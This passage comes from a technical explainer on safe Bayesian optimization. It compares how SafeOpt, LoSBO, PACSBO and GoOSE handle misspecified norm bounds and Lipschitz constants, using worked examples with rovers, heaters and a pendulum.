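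The second row shows that testing such methods by pooling runs across functions can hide a violated safety guarantee. With B four times too small, only 0.86% of all runs were unsafe, which is below the guaranteed limit of 1%. But the limit applies to each function separately, and for the worst one the rate was 13 times too high.

The correct B removed the accidents, but nearly a third of the runs never started because the bounds were too wide for SafeOpt to certify anything new. Doubling B raised that share to over two thirds.

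### Certifying from a slope limit alone

The last row of the table is Fiedler and colleagues' own alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It needs no B for safety. After a reading y, it certifies every point at distance d for which

y − E − L·d ≥ 0

where E is the largest error the sensor can make. This is the Lipschitz step with y − E as the lower bound, as in the corridor example for GoOSE.

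LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to choose among certified points. A poor kernel or multiplier can slow it down but cannot make it unsafe, so the designer can adjust both during a run. If L and E are correct, the guarantee is certain, not just probable. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid, so it can handle more settings.

LoSBO's results depend on a good value of L, though. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the test function by taking its steepest slope and adding 10%, but a real user doesn't have the function. They argue that estimating L from measurements doesn't solve the problem either, because those measurements would already have to be safe.

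Setting L too small causes the same kind of failure as setting B too small. If a rover reads 1.0 with E = 0.1 and assumes L = 0.5 per metre, it certifies the ground out to 1.8 metres. But if q can fall by 0.8 per metre, its value at that distance could be as low as 0.9 − 0.8 × 1.8 = −0.54.

LoSBO also needs the sensor's error to have a hard limit, which Gaussian noise lacks. LoSBO gives up SafeOpt's guarantee of complete exploration, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect it could fail to explore properly in some unusual cases, although they never saw this in their tests.

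### Estimating B from the readings

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps B but estimates it during the run. A neural network first estimates B. The algorithm then generates many random functions that fit the readings so far and whose norms it can calculate. It averages these norms and adds a margin, because it has tried only a limited number of functions. If the network's estimate is below this total, the algorithm raises it.

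More readings constrain the random functions more, so the required B falls. In an example with a true norm of 1, the algorithm required a B of at least 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

The estimate is reliable only if the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true one. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can fail, particularly when the true norm is very large and there are few readings. Every run starts with few readings, so the estimate is least reliable at the start. The guarantee proved in the 2024 paper covers only the estimate of B, not the safety of the whole algorithm.

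The follow-up, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, supplies the missing proof. The new algorithm ranks the norms of 1,000 random functions instead of averaging, and picks one with fewer than 80 norms above it. With the settings in the experiments, the theorem gives 99% confidence that a run is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%. This guarantee is much weaker than the usual 99% because it also allows for errors in the estimate of B.

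In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low only twice. The test was favourable, because the researchers had built these functions in much the same way as the algorithm builds its random ones. In another example, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt took unsafe measurements with B = 1 and was too cautious to find the optimum with B = 25. The new algorithm found the optimum and stayed safe. The new algorithm also tuned a real pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

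The algorithm speeds up exploration by estimating a separate B for small regions around each measured point, because q often changes most sharply where the system is unsafe. Suppose one controller setting multiplies an error by 0.9999 at every step and a slightly different one multiplies it by 1.0001. After 100,000 steps, the first shrinks the error to 0.00005 of its original size, and the second makes it 22,000 times larger. A single B for all settings would have to allow for that jump everywhere. A local B can be smaller in the safe interior, but a region at the edge may include some of the jump, in which case its B must also be large.

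The proof assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random ones. This imposes a prior on a function that is in fact fixed, as the paper acknowledges. The designer no longer has to guess B, but must trust that the random functions resemble the real one. That is probably an improvement, because readings can now correct the estimate, but the designer is still making an assumption about places nobody has measured. The 2026 bound by Jagdt and colleagues takes B and the noise level as given.

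### Limits from engineering knowledge

Fiedler and colleagues doubt that engineers can choose a cautious value for B, even if they know a lot about their machines. They review the known ways of expressing the norm and find none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. It also isn't clear what value would count as cautious.

The reply works better for L, because L is a limit on slope, which has a physical meaning. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests deriving L from physics or detailed simulations, and leaves users to judge in each case whether the result is reliable.

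Suppose an engineer is tuning a heater and knows that its temperature rises by at most 2 degrees per watt. The heater is running 20 degrees below its limit, and the thermometer is accurate to 1 degree. She can safely add (20 − 1)/2 = 9.5 watts. If she instead assumes 4 degrees per watt to be careful, she can add only 4.75 watts. If the control moves in steps of 5 watts, she then cannot take even one step, so she cannot explore at all.

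Stalling is still the better way to fail when an accident would be serious, because the engineer can see it and then use a more accurate thermometer or a finer control. A limit that is too low may give no sign until something goes wrong.

### Whether having a goal makes a wrong model more dangerous

GoOSE's safety theorem holds for any priority heuristic, so it doesn't depend on the goal. It does depend on the same kind of assumptions about q as the theorems for boundary-driven methods. If those assumptions are false, neither kind of method is guaranteed to be safe, and the question is which one takes unsafe actions more often.

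Goal-directed methods usually take fewer measurements at the edge, where a small error in the bounds matters most. In the mirrored corridor, GoOSE needed three measurements and the boundary-driven rule needed eight. If every measurement carried an independent 1% risk, the total risk would be 3.0% for GoOSE and 7.7% for the other rule.

GoOSE can move outward faster than SafeMDP on the same evidence, because it keeps extending its certified set where SafeMDP stops after one step. Suppose the bounds wrongly certify the next four cells, and the fourth is unsafe. GoOSE may send the rover straight there. SafeMDP would have to take more readings first, and a low reading could correct the bounds before the rover reached the fourth cell. This risk comes from GoOSE's rule for extending the set, not from its having a goal.

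The experiments do not show which effect is larger. Fiedler et al. and Tokmak et al. tested SafeOpt and their own algorithms, none of which pursues a target outside the certified set, so their violation rates cannot be applied to GoOSE. In GoOSE's own tests, the model either matched the functions or had been fitted to the terrain beforehand. A fair test would run GoOSE and SafeOpt on the same functions, with the same rule for extending the certified set and the same B, deliberately set too low.

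The closest evidence is the small racing-car experiment, in which SafeOpt broke the lap-time limit at a higher rate than COAT-MPC. That favours the goal-directed method, but COAT-MPC chooses its measurements differently from GoOSE.
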